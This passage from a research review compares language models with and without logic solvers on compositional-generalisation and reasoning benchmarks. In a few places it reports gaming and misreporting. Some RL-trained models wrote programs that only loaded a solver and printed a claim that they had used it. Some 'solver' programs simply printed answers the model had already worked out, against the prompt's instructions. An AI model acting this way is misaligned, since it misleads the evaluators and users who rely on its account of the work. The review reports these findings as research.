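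Lake and Baroni themselves published a neural answer in 2023. They used meta-learning, in which a network is trained on a long series of small tasks, each with its own words and meanings, so that the skill of combining words carries over from one task to the next. Katrapati and Shrivastava credit meta-learning methods, including this one, with more than 70% on the hardest SCAN and COGS splits. That somewhat overstates the results of the 2023 network, which did very well with words in new roles but still failed on longer commands and new sentence structures. The network had no symbolic component, but Lake and Baroni generated its training tasks from rules, so symbolic knowledge still entered through the training data.

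Prompting worked better on long commands. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had a language model split a command into shorter ones and translate these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. With 14 worked examples, this "least-to-most" prompting solved at least 99% of every SCAN split, including the long commands, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached 16%. As in MIRAGE, people decided how to break up the problem and the network carried out one small step at a time.

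More training on whole answers has helped less. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on example answers. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each training question and training made the exactly correct ones more likely. Besides the three tests above, they used GeoQuery, a set of geography questions such as "What states border Texas?" The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

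| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, mean of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

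Reinforcement learning gave consistent but small gains. A more detailed reward, with partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern, brought Llama to 23.4% on the longer SCAN commands, the highest score on that split. Fu and Liu also let the models try each question ten times. Within ten tries, the fine-tuned Llama got 23.8% of the long commands right, and the version trained with the detailed reward got 24.4%. So reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and added few new ones.

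The COGS scores are far above the 2020 scores of 16–35%, and pretraining is probably the main reason. The comparison is only approximate, though, because Fu and Liu list 3,000 COGS test sentences, while Kim and Linzen's set of new combinations has 21,000.

### Composed questions and rules that conflict with training

Two newer tests are harder for language models. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) has models write database queries to answer generated questions about facts in DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. A model might train on "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" The test question combines them by asking who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong results.

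At the easiest of three difficulty levels, the training questions contain up to 75% of the links in the full pattern behind a question, and at the hardest they contain up to 25%. The best model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, scored at least 0.92 on its training questions at every level. On the test questions it scored 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 as difficulty rose. A model that reliably combined what it had learned should have scored almost as well on the test questions as on the training questions, because the training questions covered every part it needed.

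Some of the loss could come from DBpedia's odd vocabulary, so Schmidt and colleagues ran a second version in which the prompt included solved examples covering all the parts. The best score rose to 0.57, which is still poor for a task that required only combining those parts. They see this as a sign of a possibly fundamental weakness, but their evidence is too limited to support that. The models were GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind current ones, and the team had the resources for only a few fine-tuning runs. They also did not test a hybrid system on the same questions, so CompoST shows a weakness in some language models but not that a symbolic component would fix it.

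Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, set rules against habit. They gave 11 language models a small programming language similar to C, together with its complete formal rules, and had them predict the final values of a program's variables. In one version, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the symbols. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, on short programs written by people, with one of the two styles of rules that they tried:

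| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B with chain of thought | 77 | 8 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most models did much better with new symbols than with familiar symbols whose meanings had been swapped, so they could read and apply the rules but had trouble ignoring what + usually means. A preliminary test supports this, since most models were nearly perfect at matching a formal rule to its description in English.

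Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a language model can follow rules that contradict its training, at least over short stretches. On machine-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings and 26% with swapped meanings. When the models also had to write out every rule and intermediate state, none got more than 35% of the short programs entirely right. Several generations of models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current systems.

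In a simpler follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), open models of up to 32 billion weights only had to decide whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% when symbols had their usual meanings, 77% when the meanings were swapped and 98% when the symbols were new. Across all the models, though, the median drop was larger for new symbols (32 points) than for swapped meanings (19 points), so the effect of familiar symbols is less uniform than the first study suggested. The scoring was also strict enough that a model got no credit if it correctly explained that a program takes a remainder after division by zero but cited the neighbouring rule number.

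A conventional interpreter handles swapped symbols as easily as ordinary ones, and Thimmaiah and colleagues used interpreters to compute the correct answers. When the rules are already formal, a language model can avoid the problem by passing the program to an interpreter.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

A network that passes one of these tests has shown behavioural systematicity, meaning that it gives correct answers on new combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about a different property, which *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) calls representational systematicity. In a network with this property, internal states are built from reusable parts, so that "John" makes roughly the same contribution to "John loves Mary" as to "Mary loves John".

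Vegner and colleagues compare the problem to one in animal psychology. In one task, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed one. Success seemed to show that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were instead responding to how varied the display was.

A pass means more when the combinations differ more from those in training. Vegner and colleagues grade the tests on a scale Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word keeps a position it had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training, and it comes closest to what people do. On this scale, the random split of SCAN probably tests only weak systematicity, so the early networks' 99.8%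 on it was not impressive. The "jump" split is meant to test strong systematicity, but without embedded clauses, and COGS requires strong systematicity throughout.

Bastings and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, because simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on it.

Low scores can also be misleading, and part of the well-known gap in COGS came from its notation. The formulas in COGS number each variable by the position of a word, so a network can interpret a sentence correctly and still be marked wrong for writing x5 instead of x4. *ReCOGS* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) identified three incidental details of this kind. When the format was revised without changing the meaning of the formulas, the same kinds of network did much better on new structures.

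One way forward is to examine the network's internal states directly. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured how well the state for a phrase can be computed from the states for its parts. Write Φ(e) for the network's internal state on expression e, ∘ for joining two expressions, and ⋆ for an operation that a small helper model learns. Their "homomorphism error" is the average distance between

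Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂).

One measure of how a network combines words is the error in predicting its state for "jump twice" from its states for "jump" and "twice". In small Transformers trained on commands similar to SCAN's, with varying numbers of nonsense words mixed in, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the networks to reduce the error also improved their accuracy.

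The measure may predict accuracy for some reason other than what the network had learned about combining meanings. In the training experiment, An and Du defined the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states for its two words. The helper model received both of those states, so it could learn to average them whatever the network had learned.

Other researchers have found symbol-like structure inside networks, but a network may contain such structure without using it. Vegner and colleagues describe a Transformer whose internal states encoded exactly the variables that a task required. It still failed on new combinations, and succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received those variables explicitly. This result favours hybrids, because an explicit component forces the system to use the structure. In MIRAGE, the stored rules are systematic by construction and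 anyone can read them, but the Transformer relied on word order when it lacked the priority symbols.

### From artificial languages to ordinary text

The control that makes these tests informative also makes them unlike ordinary language. Every SCAN command has exactly one meaning. COGS is closer to English. Its sentence types account for 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of real text, but a program filled in the words, producing sentences such as "Charlie worshipped the cake". Neither test contains idioms, and meaning never depends on who is speaking or what came before. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accepted idioms and words whose meaning changes with context as exceptions to systematicity.

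Results do not carry over reliably even between artificial tests. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which the same methods ranked differently on different datasets, although all the datasets were meant to measure compositional generalisation. If rankings on SCAN do not predict rankings on COGS, there is little reason to expect them to predict how well methods handle contracts or medical notes.

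Pretraining also makes these tests harder to interpret. COGS withholds "hedgehog" from the object position during training, but the web text used to pretrain a language model contains the word in every position. The model's score may therefore reflect memory as much as composition. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks trained from scratch for the purpose, which excludes the models people actually use. The tests of swapped meanings partly avoid this problem, because few training texts use + for subtraction.

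The near-perfect hybrid scores are even harder to extend to ordinary prose. Noviello and colleagues tested MIRAGE only on SCAN, where a complete and correct grammar exists, and small errors in that grammar ruined its performance. Nobody has a complete grammar of English that also assigns the right meaning to every sentence. Schmidt and colleagues note that earlier systems for turning questions into database queries, which modelled sentence structure explicitly, typically needed a grammar or labelled examples for each new domain. These tests support a symbolic component for languages whose rules are known, such as programming languages and query languages. For ordinary prose, the advantage depends on how well a system can obtain the rules from text, which SCAN, COGS and CFQ do little to measure.

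## Trials of language models with and without a logic solver

MIRAGE received the rules of SCAN ready-made, but a solver pipeline uses a language model to extract its rules from ordinary prose. Several teams have tested the same model on the same questions with and without a solver. The solver helped most when a problem required searching through many combinations, and it often made results worse when the difficulty lay in the wording.

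### From a puzzle to an answer

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) gives its models a small puzzle as a worked example. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3, from left to right. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and a different favourite colour (yellow, white or red). The person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow. The spaghetti eater likes yellow. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red. Eric is the spaghetti eater, and Peter lives directly to his left.

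The pipeline starts with formalisation. The language model turns every name, lunch and colour into a variable whose value is a house number, and every clue into a condition:

|red − yellow| = 1

spaghetti = yellow

|pizza − red| = 1

Peter = spaghetti − 1

spaghetti = Eric

It adds that no two names share a house, and likewise for lunches and colours.

Next, the pipeline runs the solver, which tries values and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Eric can't live in house 1, because Peter lives to his left. Suppose he lives in house 2. Then spaghetti and yellow also belong to house 2, and red belongs to house 1 or 3. Either way, the red house's only neighbour is house 2, so the pizza eater must live there. But house 2 already has spaghetti, so the solver abandons this branch and moves Eric to house 3. This determines the rest of the solution, in which Arnold has pizza and likes white,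 Peter has grilled cheese and likes red, and Eric has spaghetti and likes yellow.

If the program crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to the model and asks for a new version. He and Wang allowed up to ten attempts. When GPT-4o wrote Prolog, a logic programming language, without a worked example, its accuracy on arithmetic problems with large numbers rose from 49% after one attempt to 71% after ten. With Python, which is much more common in training data, it rose only from 75% to 76%. This method can't fix a program that runs but misstates a clue, because such a program produces no error message.

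Finally, the pipeline turns the solver's output into an answer. For a puzzle, it reads off the solution. If the question is whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a theorem prover tries to prove the conclusion and then its negation. The answer is "true" if the first proof succeeds, "false" if the second does, and "uncertain" if neither does. Many pipelines fall back on chain of thought when the program won't run, so a pipeline's published score may include questions that the solver never answered.

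### Logic-LM, LINC, SatLM and CLOVER

Logic-LM (Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate the whole problem into symbolic form at once, passes the translation to one of several solvers and uses the solver's error messages to repair it. LINC (Olausson and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate the whole problem several times, with some randomness, runs a theorem prover on each translation and takes a majority vote on the results. Voting corrects occasional translation errors, but not errors that the model makes nearly every time.

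SatLM (Ye and colleagues, 2023) states the problem as a set of constraints and passes them to a satisfiability solver, which looks for values that meet all of them. Such a solver can also test whether a conclusion follows, by checking whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. CLOVER (Ryu and colleagues, 2025) splits each sentence into its logical parts, translates them and builds up the full formula. It then compares candidate formulas by checking whether they are equivalent, or by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false.

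The early papers reported large gains over prompting alone. But as Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, those results predate models that reason at length before they answer. The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran Logic-LM, LINC and CLOVER with newer models. They had to change Logic-LM's prompts because recent models often answered the question instead of formalising it.

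### Why a solver helps with zebra puzzles but not with science facts

ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 puzzles like the one about Arnold, Peter and Eric, each with two to six houses and two to six features (such as name, lunch and colour). GPT-4o solved 28.2% of them with chain of thought. He and Wang found that it solved 71.7% when it wrote a Python program and left the search to a constraint solver. On the hard puzzles, the solver raised accuracy from 8.9% to 62.1%.

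The size of the search explains most of this. With H houses, the values of one feature can go into the houses in H! orders (H × (H − 1) × … × 1). Each of the F features has its own order, independent of the others, so the number of possible arrangements is

(H!)^F.

He and Wang mistakenly give the number of possible arrangements as H! × F instead of (H!)^F, which makes the problem look far easier than it is. For three houses and three features, the correct number is 216, not 18. For six of each, it is about 140 quadrillion, not 4,320.

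He and Wang also report accuracy by puzzle size. In the table below, the model without a solver is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did slightly better than GPT-4o with chain of thought (33.4% overall). The other two models wrote Python for a solver after seeing one worked example.

| Houses and features | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no solver (%) | GPT-4o, solver (%) | CodeLlama 13B, solver (%) |
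|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 216 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 60 |
| 4 and 4 | 331,776 | 10 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 5 and 5 | about 25 billion | 0 | 42.5 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | about 140 quadrillion | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

A model that reasons in prose has to keep track of everything it has tried and ruled out. With a solver, it only has to translate the clues, whose number grows much more slowly than the number of possible arrangements. Accuracy still falls as the puzzles get larger, and translation may not be the only reason. When GPT-4o wrote Prolog, it solved 75% of the puzzles with five houses and three features but none with five houses and four features. Such a sudden drop looks more like programs running out of time than clues becoming harder to translate.

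Much of the solver's success also depended on the worked example, which turned each clue into one line of code. Without the example, GPT-4o scored 38.1% with Python and 28.9% with Prolog, and the Prolog score was hardly better than the score with chain of thought. The model tended to write its own step-by-step procedure instead and skip some of the reasoning.

EntailmentBank gave the opposite result. Its questions supply facts from school science, which the system has to connect to a hypothesis through intermediate conclusions. On 300 of these questions, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% with Prolog. The questions require little search, and the main difficulty is recognizing how differently worded facts relate to each other. For example, one fact is that plants reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere when they absorb it. To use this in a proof, a program needs consistent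 symbols for absorbing, amounts and reduction, and any background rule the text leaves out. This is the same gap as in the example of Hazel the Australian Cattle Dog, and a single missing link makes the proof fail.

The comparison is not quite fair to the solver, because He and Wang tested it on EntailmentBank only with Prolog and without a worked example. That was also their weakest set-up on ZebraLogic, where adding a worked example raised the score by 30 points. But the same gain on EntailmentBank would bring the solver to only about 57%, far below chain of thought.

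Results on arithmetic fit the same explanation. On ordinary school word problems, GPT-4o did better with chain of thought (94.6%) than with Python and no worked example (87.7%). When the problems contained numbers of up to seven digits, chain of thought dropped to 69.1%, while Prolog with a worked example reached 78.0%. The wording was equally easy in both versions, but the larger numbers made the calculation hard enough for exact computation to help.

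### Models that reason at length

GPT-4o, released in 2024, does not reason at length before it answers. Amonkar and colleagues compared four models that do (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two that do not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model either solved a problem directly or wrote a program to solve it, in plain Python or for the solver Z3, and had up to five rounds to repair the program. The models were tested on 100 problems from ZebraLogic and 100 from each of three sets about scheduling calendars, trips and meetings.

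Formalising problems was less accurate than solving them directly in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. (The abstract gives 15, but the paper's breakdown, 12 for the reasoning models and 4 for the others, adds up to 16.) The weakest model, Qwen2.5, did better when it formalised. The reasoning models usually wrote less before a program than before an answer, so formalising may still need less computation where it is no more accurate.

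Programs failed more often as problems grew, although the search-space argument predicts that a solver should help at least with the largest problems. In 10 of 12 combinations, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest. Most of the faulty programs the team examined misstated a constraint, and a longer problem offers more chances to do so. If a model translates each constraint correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all of them right in about 82% of problems with ten constraints but only about 55% of problems with thirty.

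Reasoning at length doesn't remove the search problem either. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results, without a solver, on grid puzzles of increasing difficulty. For nine types of puzzle, GPT-5 solved none of the five hard instances of each type, although for six of these types it had solved at least four of five at normal difficulty. These puzzles are not language tasks, and the results include no comparison with a solver. The results suggest that longer reasoning lets a model handle larger searches, but only up to a limit.

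Reasoning models asked to formalise a problem often solve it first. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on ZebraLogic, two kinds of scheduling problem and a block-stacking task. Although the prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, they tried out or ruled out values in their reasoning in 85% of cases, and this took up 24% of all the reasoning they wrote.

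The program usually worked out the answer from scratch. But about 9% of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 just printed it. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed an answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. Scoring only final answers can't distinguish these cases, so a trial's "solver" score may partly measure the model's own problem-solving.

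Amonkar and colleagues also separated writing a program from solving the problem. They replaced the details of the scheduling problems with labels such as "Person1" and "T1" and supplied the real values only when the program ran, so the models had almost nothing to solve with. The amount of solving in the models' reasoning fell by 97%, while accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On these problems, the models could write equally good programs without working out the answer first. The team tested only two models, and the method works only where the details of a problem can be separated from its structure.

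### Checking a proof one step at a time

Translating a whole problem at once is fragile, since one bad formula can spoil everything. Canoğlu and Qara have the language model do the reasoning and use a theorem prover to check and extend it. Their method has three stages:

1. The model writes a proof as a list of small steps. Each step makes a claim and names its supports, which are the premises or earlier steps that it relies on. The model also gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
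2. The system formalises each step separately, and the prover checks whether the supports entail the claim. The system keeps the steps that pass and drops the rest.
3. If the verdict is true or false, the system returns it unchanged. If it is uncertain, the prover makes its own attempt to settle the question.

Write P for the premises, D⁺ for the steps that passed, h for the conclusion and ⊢ for "proves". In the third stage, the prover tests

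P ∪ D⁺ ⊢ h, and then P ∪ D⁺ ⊢ ¬h.

If either test succeeds, the answer changes to true or false accordingly. (The full version also tries sub-goals that the model has proposed.)

Suppose the premises are that every dog barks, that anything that barks wakes the baby, and that Rex is a dog. The question is whether Rex wakes the baby. The model derives "Rex barks" but stops there and answers "uncertain". The prover confirms that step, combines it with the premise about the baby, and changes the answer to "true".

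Logically, the checked steps add nothing, because whatever follows from them already follows from the premises. They can help in practice because the translation into logic is imperfect. Canoğlu and Qara suggest that a checked step may supply an intermediate fact that the translation of the whole problem missed.

Canoğlu and Qara used four benchmarks. FOLIO consists of problems that experts wrote in fairly natural English, with about five premises each. The trial used 182 of them and left out 22 with known errors. ProofWriter problems are generated by a program and have about 15 short, regular premises. The trial used 225 that need one to five reasoning steps. ProverQA pairs text written by a language model with labels that a prover has checked. The trial used 210 problems from its hard section, which have about 18 premises and need six to nine steps. PrOntoQA, with 200 problems about fictional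 characters, has only true and false as answers. It is now so easy that it serves only to check that the systems run correctly.

The five models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The first four are small or fast versions, and Grok ran with low reasoning effort. The table gives the five models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
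|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answer only | 80.0 | 83.2 | 65.4 | 95.2 |
| Model alone, chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 99.5 |
| Whole-problem formalisation | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 100.0 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 | 100.0 |
| CLOVER | 76.0 | 93.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 |
| Step-by-step checking | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 100.0 |

Step-by-step checking scored highest on FOLIO and ProverQA, about five points ahead of Logic-LM on each. These leads are statistically significant for the average over the five models. The method also beat Logic-LM for every model on both datasets, but only one of these ten differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

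Formalising the whole problem scored 77.5% on FOLIO, below the plain model's 80.9%, but 97.2% on ProofWriter, well above the plain model's 87.0%. The likely reason is that ProofWriter's sentences follow a few patterns that are easy to turn into formulas, while FOLIO's are more varied. On FOLIO, whole-problem formalisation seldom called a true conclusion false or a false one true. Its errors were mostly failures to find a proof, and it recognised only 71% of the true conclusions and 62% of the false ones. Logic-LM scored higher than the plain model on FOLIO, but Canoğlu and Qara ran it with chain of thought as a fallback, so some of its correct answers came from the model alone.

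The third stage changed 378 answers across all models and benchmarks. Of these changes, 326 gave a right answer, 19 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 33 replaced one wrong answer with another. Most of the 52 changes that gave wrong answers happened because the formalised premises contradicted each other, and a prover can prove anything from contradictory premises.

These corrections were possible because the models wrongly answered "uncertain" far more often than they gave a wrong definite answer. On ProverQA problems with a definite answer, they answered "uncertain" 47% of the time. Across the three benchmarks that allow "uncertain", about 93% of the steps they proposed passed the prover's check. But the models stopped too soon, and on ProverQA the proofs that ended in "uncertain" were only about half as long as the successful ones.

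Canoğlu and Qara also tested variations of the third stage. When the prover used only the premises, without the checked steps, it still achieved most of the improvement. When they added all of the model's steps, including those that had failed the check, the number of right answers changed to wrong ones rose from 19 to 89. The check is therefore useful, but most of the gain comes from giving the prover a second attempt at questions that the model had left open.

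A model that stops too soon might also do better if it were just told to continue, but Canoğlu and Qara did not test this. Their method also takes a lot of computation, since the models proposed about four steps per problem and each step needs its own formalisation. Part of the advantage over chain of thought could therefore come from the extra computation. The prover never checks the conclusion itself when the model answers "true" or "false", so those answers have no formal guarantee.

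*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also checks one step at a time, using a program that keeps a table of the remaining possibilities in a grid puzzle. After each step, a second version of the system shows the model which unknown has the fewest options left. With Claude Haiku, this version solved 97% of 35 puzzles selected from ZebraLogic, while chain of thought solved none.

These figures are weak evidence. On the team's own 14 puzzles, chain of thought also scored zero, even on easy ones with three people. In the team's printed example, the model reasons correctly and then contradicts itself when it lists the final answer. The team also acknowledges that a fault in its answer-reading program affected the baselines for a larger model, Claude Sonnet. Its most useful finding is that hints alone were enough to reach 100% in a separate experiment, while checking alone reached 72%.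 As in Canoğlu and Qara's trial, the models made few false steps and had more trouble working out which steps led to the solution.

### Small models

Small models seem to have the most to gain from a solver because they are worse than larger models at searching and calculating. Whether they gain depends on who or what translates the problem into formal logic.

Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, ran Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A router sorts each question into arithmetic, algebra, logic or word problems by the types of words it contains, such as numbers, names and "if". It sends the first three kinds to exact solvers and only the word problems to the language model. On 100 test questions, 25 of each kind, this system was right 98.3% of the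 time. The best alternative, in which the same model wrote a Python program for every question, scored 72.0%.

Logic questions account for 21 of those 26 points, since the router got all of them right and the model's own programs only 16%. But in the router system, a hand-written parser rather than the model formalises the logic questions, turning sentences such as "Felix is a cat" into facts. This works because the questions come from RuleTaker, a generated dataset whose sentences follow a few fixed patterns. The trial shows that exact solvers are fast and reliable once someone has written the translation step by hand. The router answered a logic question in about two milliseconds, while the language model took more than two minutes on a word problem.

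*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies the type of problem, chooses one of four solvers and has the language model itself translate the problem into that solver's language. The test mixed PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO with puzzles about the order of seven objects and problems about matching patients to clinical trials. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

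| Model | Best result without a solver | With solvers | With solvers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 92.1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.2 | 73.4 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 8.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 56.0 | 26.2 | 59.6 |

With the solvers, GPT-4o scored 17 points higher and Llama scored 41 points lower. Between 60% and 80% of the small models' errors were formulas that the solver could not parse. Xu and colleagues then trained the small models on about 5,000 formalisations by GPT-4o, which improved their results greatly. Even so, only the model specialised in programming did better with solvers than without.

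Here too, the large models had trouble with FOLIO when they used a solver. GPT-4o scored 69.1% with a solver and up to 76.0% without one, while DeepSeek scored 52.0% with a solver and up to 73.5% without one. Two separate teams using different models and pipelines have now found that formalising whole FOLIO problems can lower accuracy.

He and Wang's results for CodeLlama, a programming model with 13 billion weights, look more encouraging. With a solver and a worked example, CodeLlama solved 35.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, more than GPT-4o solved with chain of thought. But it was writing in Python, the language it specialises in, and had a template to follow. The models in Xu and colleagues' trial had to write in formal languages that are rare in training data. Small models apparently benefit from a solver only if they have a familiar language, an example to copy or extra training.

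### The strongest models of 2026

The strongest model tested both with and without a solver in these comparisons is GPT-5, released in 2025. Searches in December 2026 found no such trial of the strongest models available then.

The closest evidence comes from *SAT-RL*, in which Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to call solvers while working on a problem. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. On SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles about whether a list of constraints can all hold at once, the trained model scored 97.2%, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Sun and Meel did not run either of those two models both with and without a solver.

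The same model scored 14.1% before training, but comparing against that score greatly exaggerates the benefit, because fewer than a fifth of its responses had an answer in the required format. A better baseline is the same model trained to use programming tools without being encouraged to use solvers, which scored 83.5%. Removing the reward for correct formulas lowered accuracy to 91.2%, and the model sometimes wrote programs that only loaded the solver and printed a message saying they had done so.

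On Enigmata, a broader collection of puzzles that it had not trained on, the small model with solvers scored 59.9%, up from 33.9% before training. Claude Sonnet 5, a strong general model, scored 72.5%. A solver might help Claude Sonnet 5 too, since it failed on more than a quarter of the puzzles, but Sun and Meel did not test this.

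## Audits of the translation from language into logic

The trials of solver pipelines scored final answers. A right answer can come from formulas that mistranslate the text, and a wrong one does not show which formula was at fault. Several teams have since examined the formulas and found many mistranslations, including some in the datasets that researchers use to grade translations. They also found rapid progress in one area, university mathematics.

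As the example of Rex showed, a solver guarantees the derivation but not the translation. Each step of a derivation follows an exact rule, but no exact rules exist for translating English sentences into formulas. A proof can therefore be valid even if the formalisation is unfaithful, that is, if its formulas differ in meaning from the text.

### One sentence, three formalisations

Checking whether a formula is faithful would be easy if each sentence had one correct formula. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, show that it often has several. They give three candidates for "Every student passed some exam":

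A: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

B: ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

C: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

Formula A represents passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Formula B combines the exam and the passing into a single property of the student. Formula C represents passing as getting a sufficient grade.

Each formula depends on three choices that the sentence leaves open. The first is the vocabulary, the list of symbols that the formula may use. The second is the intended meaning of each symbol. Formula A doesn't specify that "Passed" means passed, and a solver would behave identically if every symbol had a meaningless name. The third is a background theory, a set of assumptions such as "no one is both a student and an exam". Brunello and colleagues call the three together an ontology.

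These choices affect what a solver can conclude. Suppose the text continues: "Ana is a student. She passed no exam other than logic." From A, a solver can derive that Ana passed logic. From B it can't, because B contains no exams. The conclusion returns if the background theory includes this axiom, in which ↔ means "if and only if":

∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

With this axiom, A and B are equivalent, so whether B is good enough depends on the rest of the text and the accompanying axioms.

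The sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that there was one exam that every student passed, a reading that uses the same vocabulary as A but makes a stronger claim. A grader with a single reference formula will mark a system wrong for choosing a different reading or vocabulary. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the system the vocabulary and its meanings, then testing whether its formula is logically equivalent to the reference. This makes grading exact but doesn't test how well the system chooses a vocabulary, and they found no work that evaluates this directly.

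### Types of translation error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts unfaithful formalisations into mistranslations, omissions, inventions and contradictions. The table gives simple examples of the main types and also covers the problem of unstated knowledge.

| Error | Text | Formalisation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | Every dog barks. | ∃x (Dog(x) ∧ Barks(x)) | Only some dog barks, so nothing follows about Rex |
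| Wrong scope | If anyone cheats, the exam is void. | (∀x Cheats(x)) → Void | The solver can't conclude that the exam is void unless everyone cheats |
| Wrong direction | Every dog barks. | ∀x (Barks(x) → Dog(x)) | A barking seal is a dog |
| Dropped condition | Every dog barks. | ∀x Barks(x) | Everything barks |
| Omitted premise | Every dog barks. Rex is a dog. | ∀x (Dog(x) → Barks(x)) | The solver can't tell whether Rex barks |
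| Invented premise | Rex is a dog. Does Rex bark? | Dog(rex), Barks(rex) | The formulas assume the answer |
| Unstated common knowledge | Every dog barks. Hazel is an Australian Cattle Dog. | Both sentences, correctly translated | The solver can't tell whether Hazel barks |

The translation in the last row contains no mistake, though it leaves out the rule that Australian Cattle Dogs are dogs. Adding the rule would go beyond the text, but without it the solver misses an inference that any reader would make.

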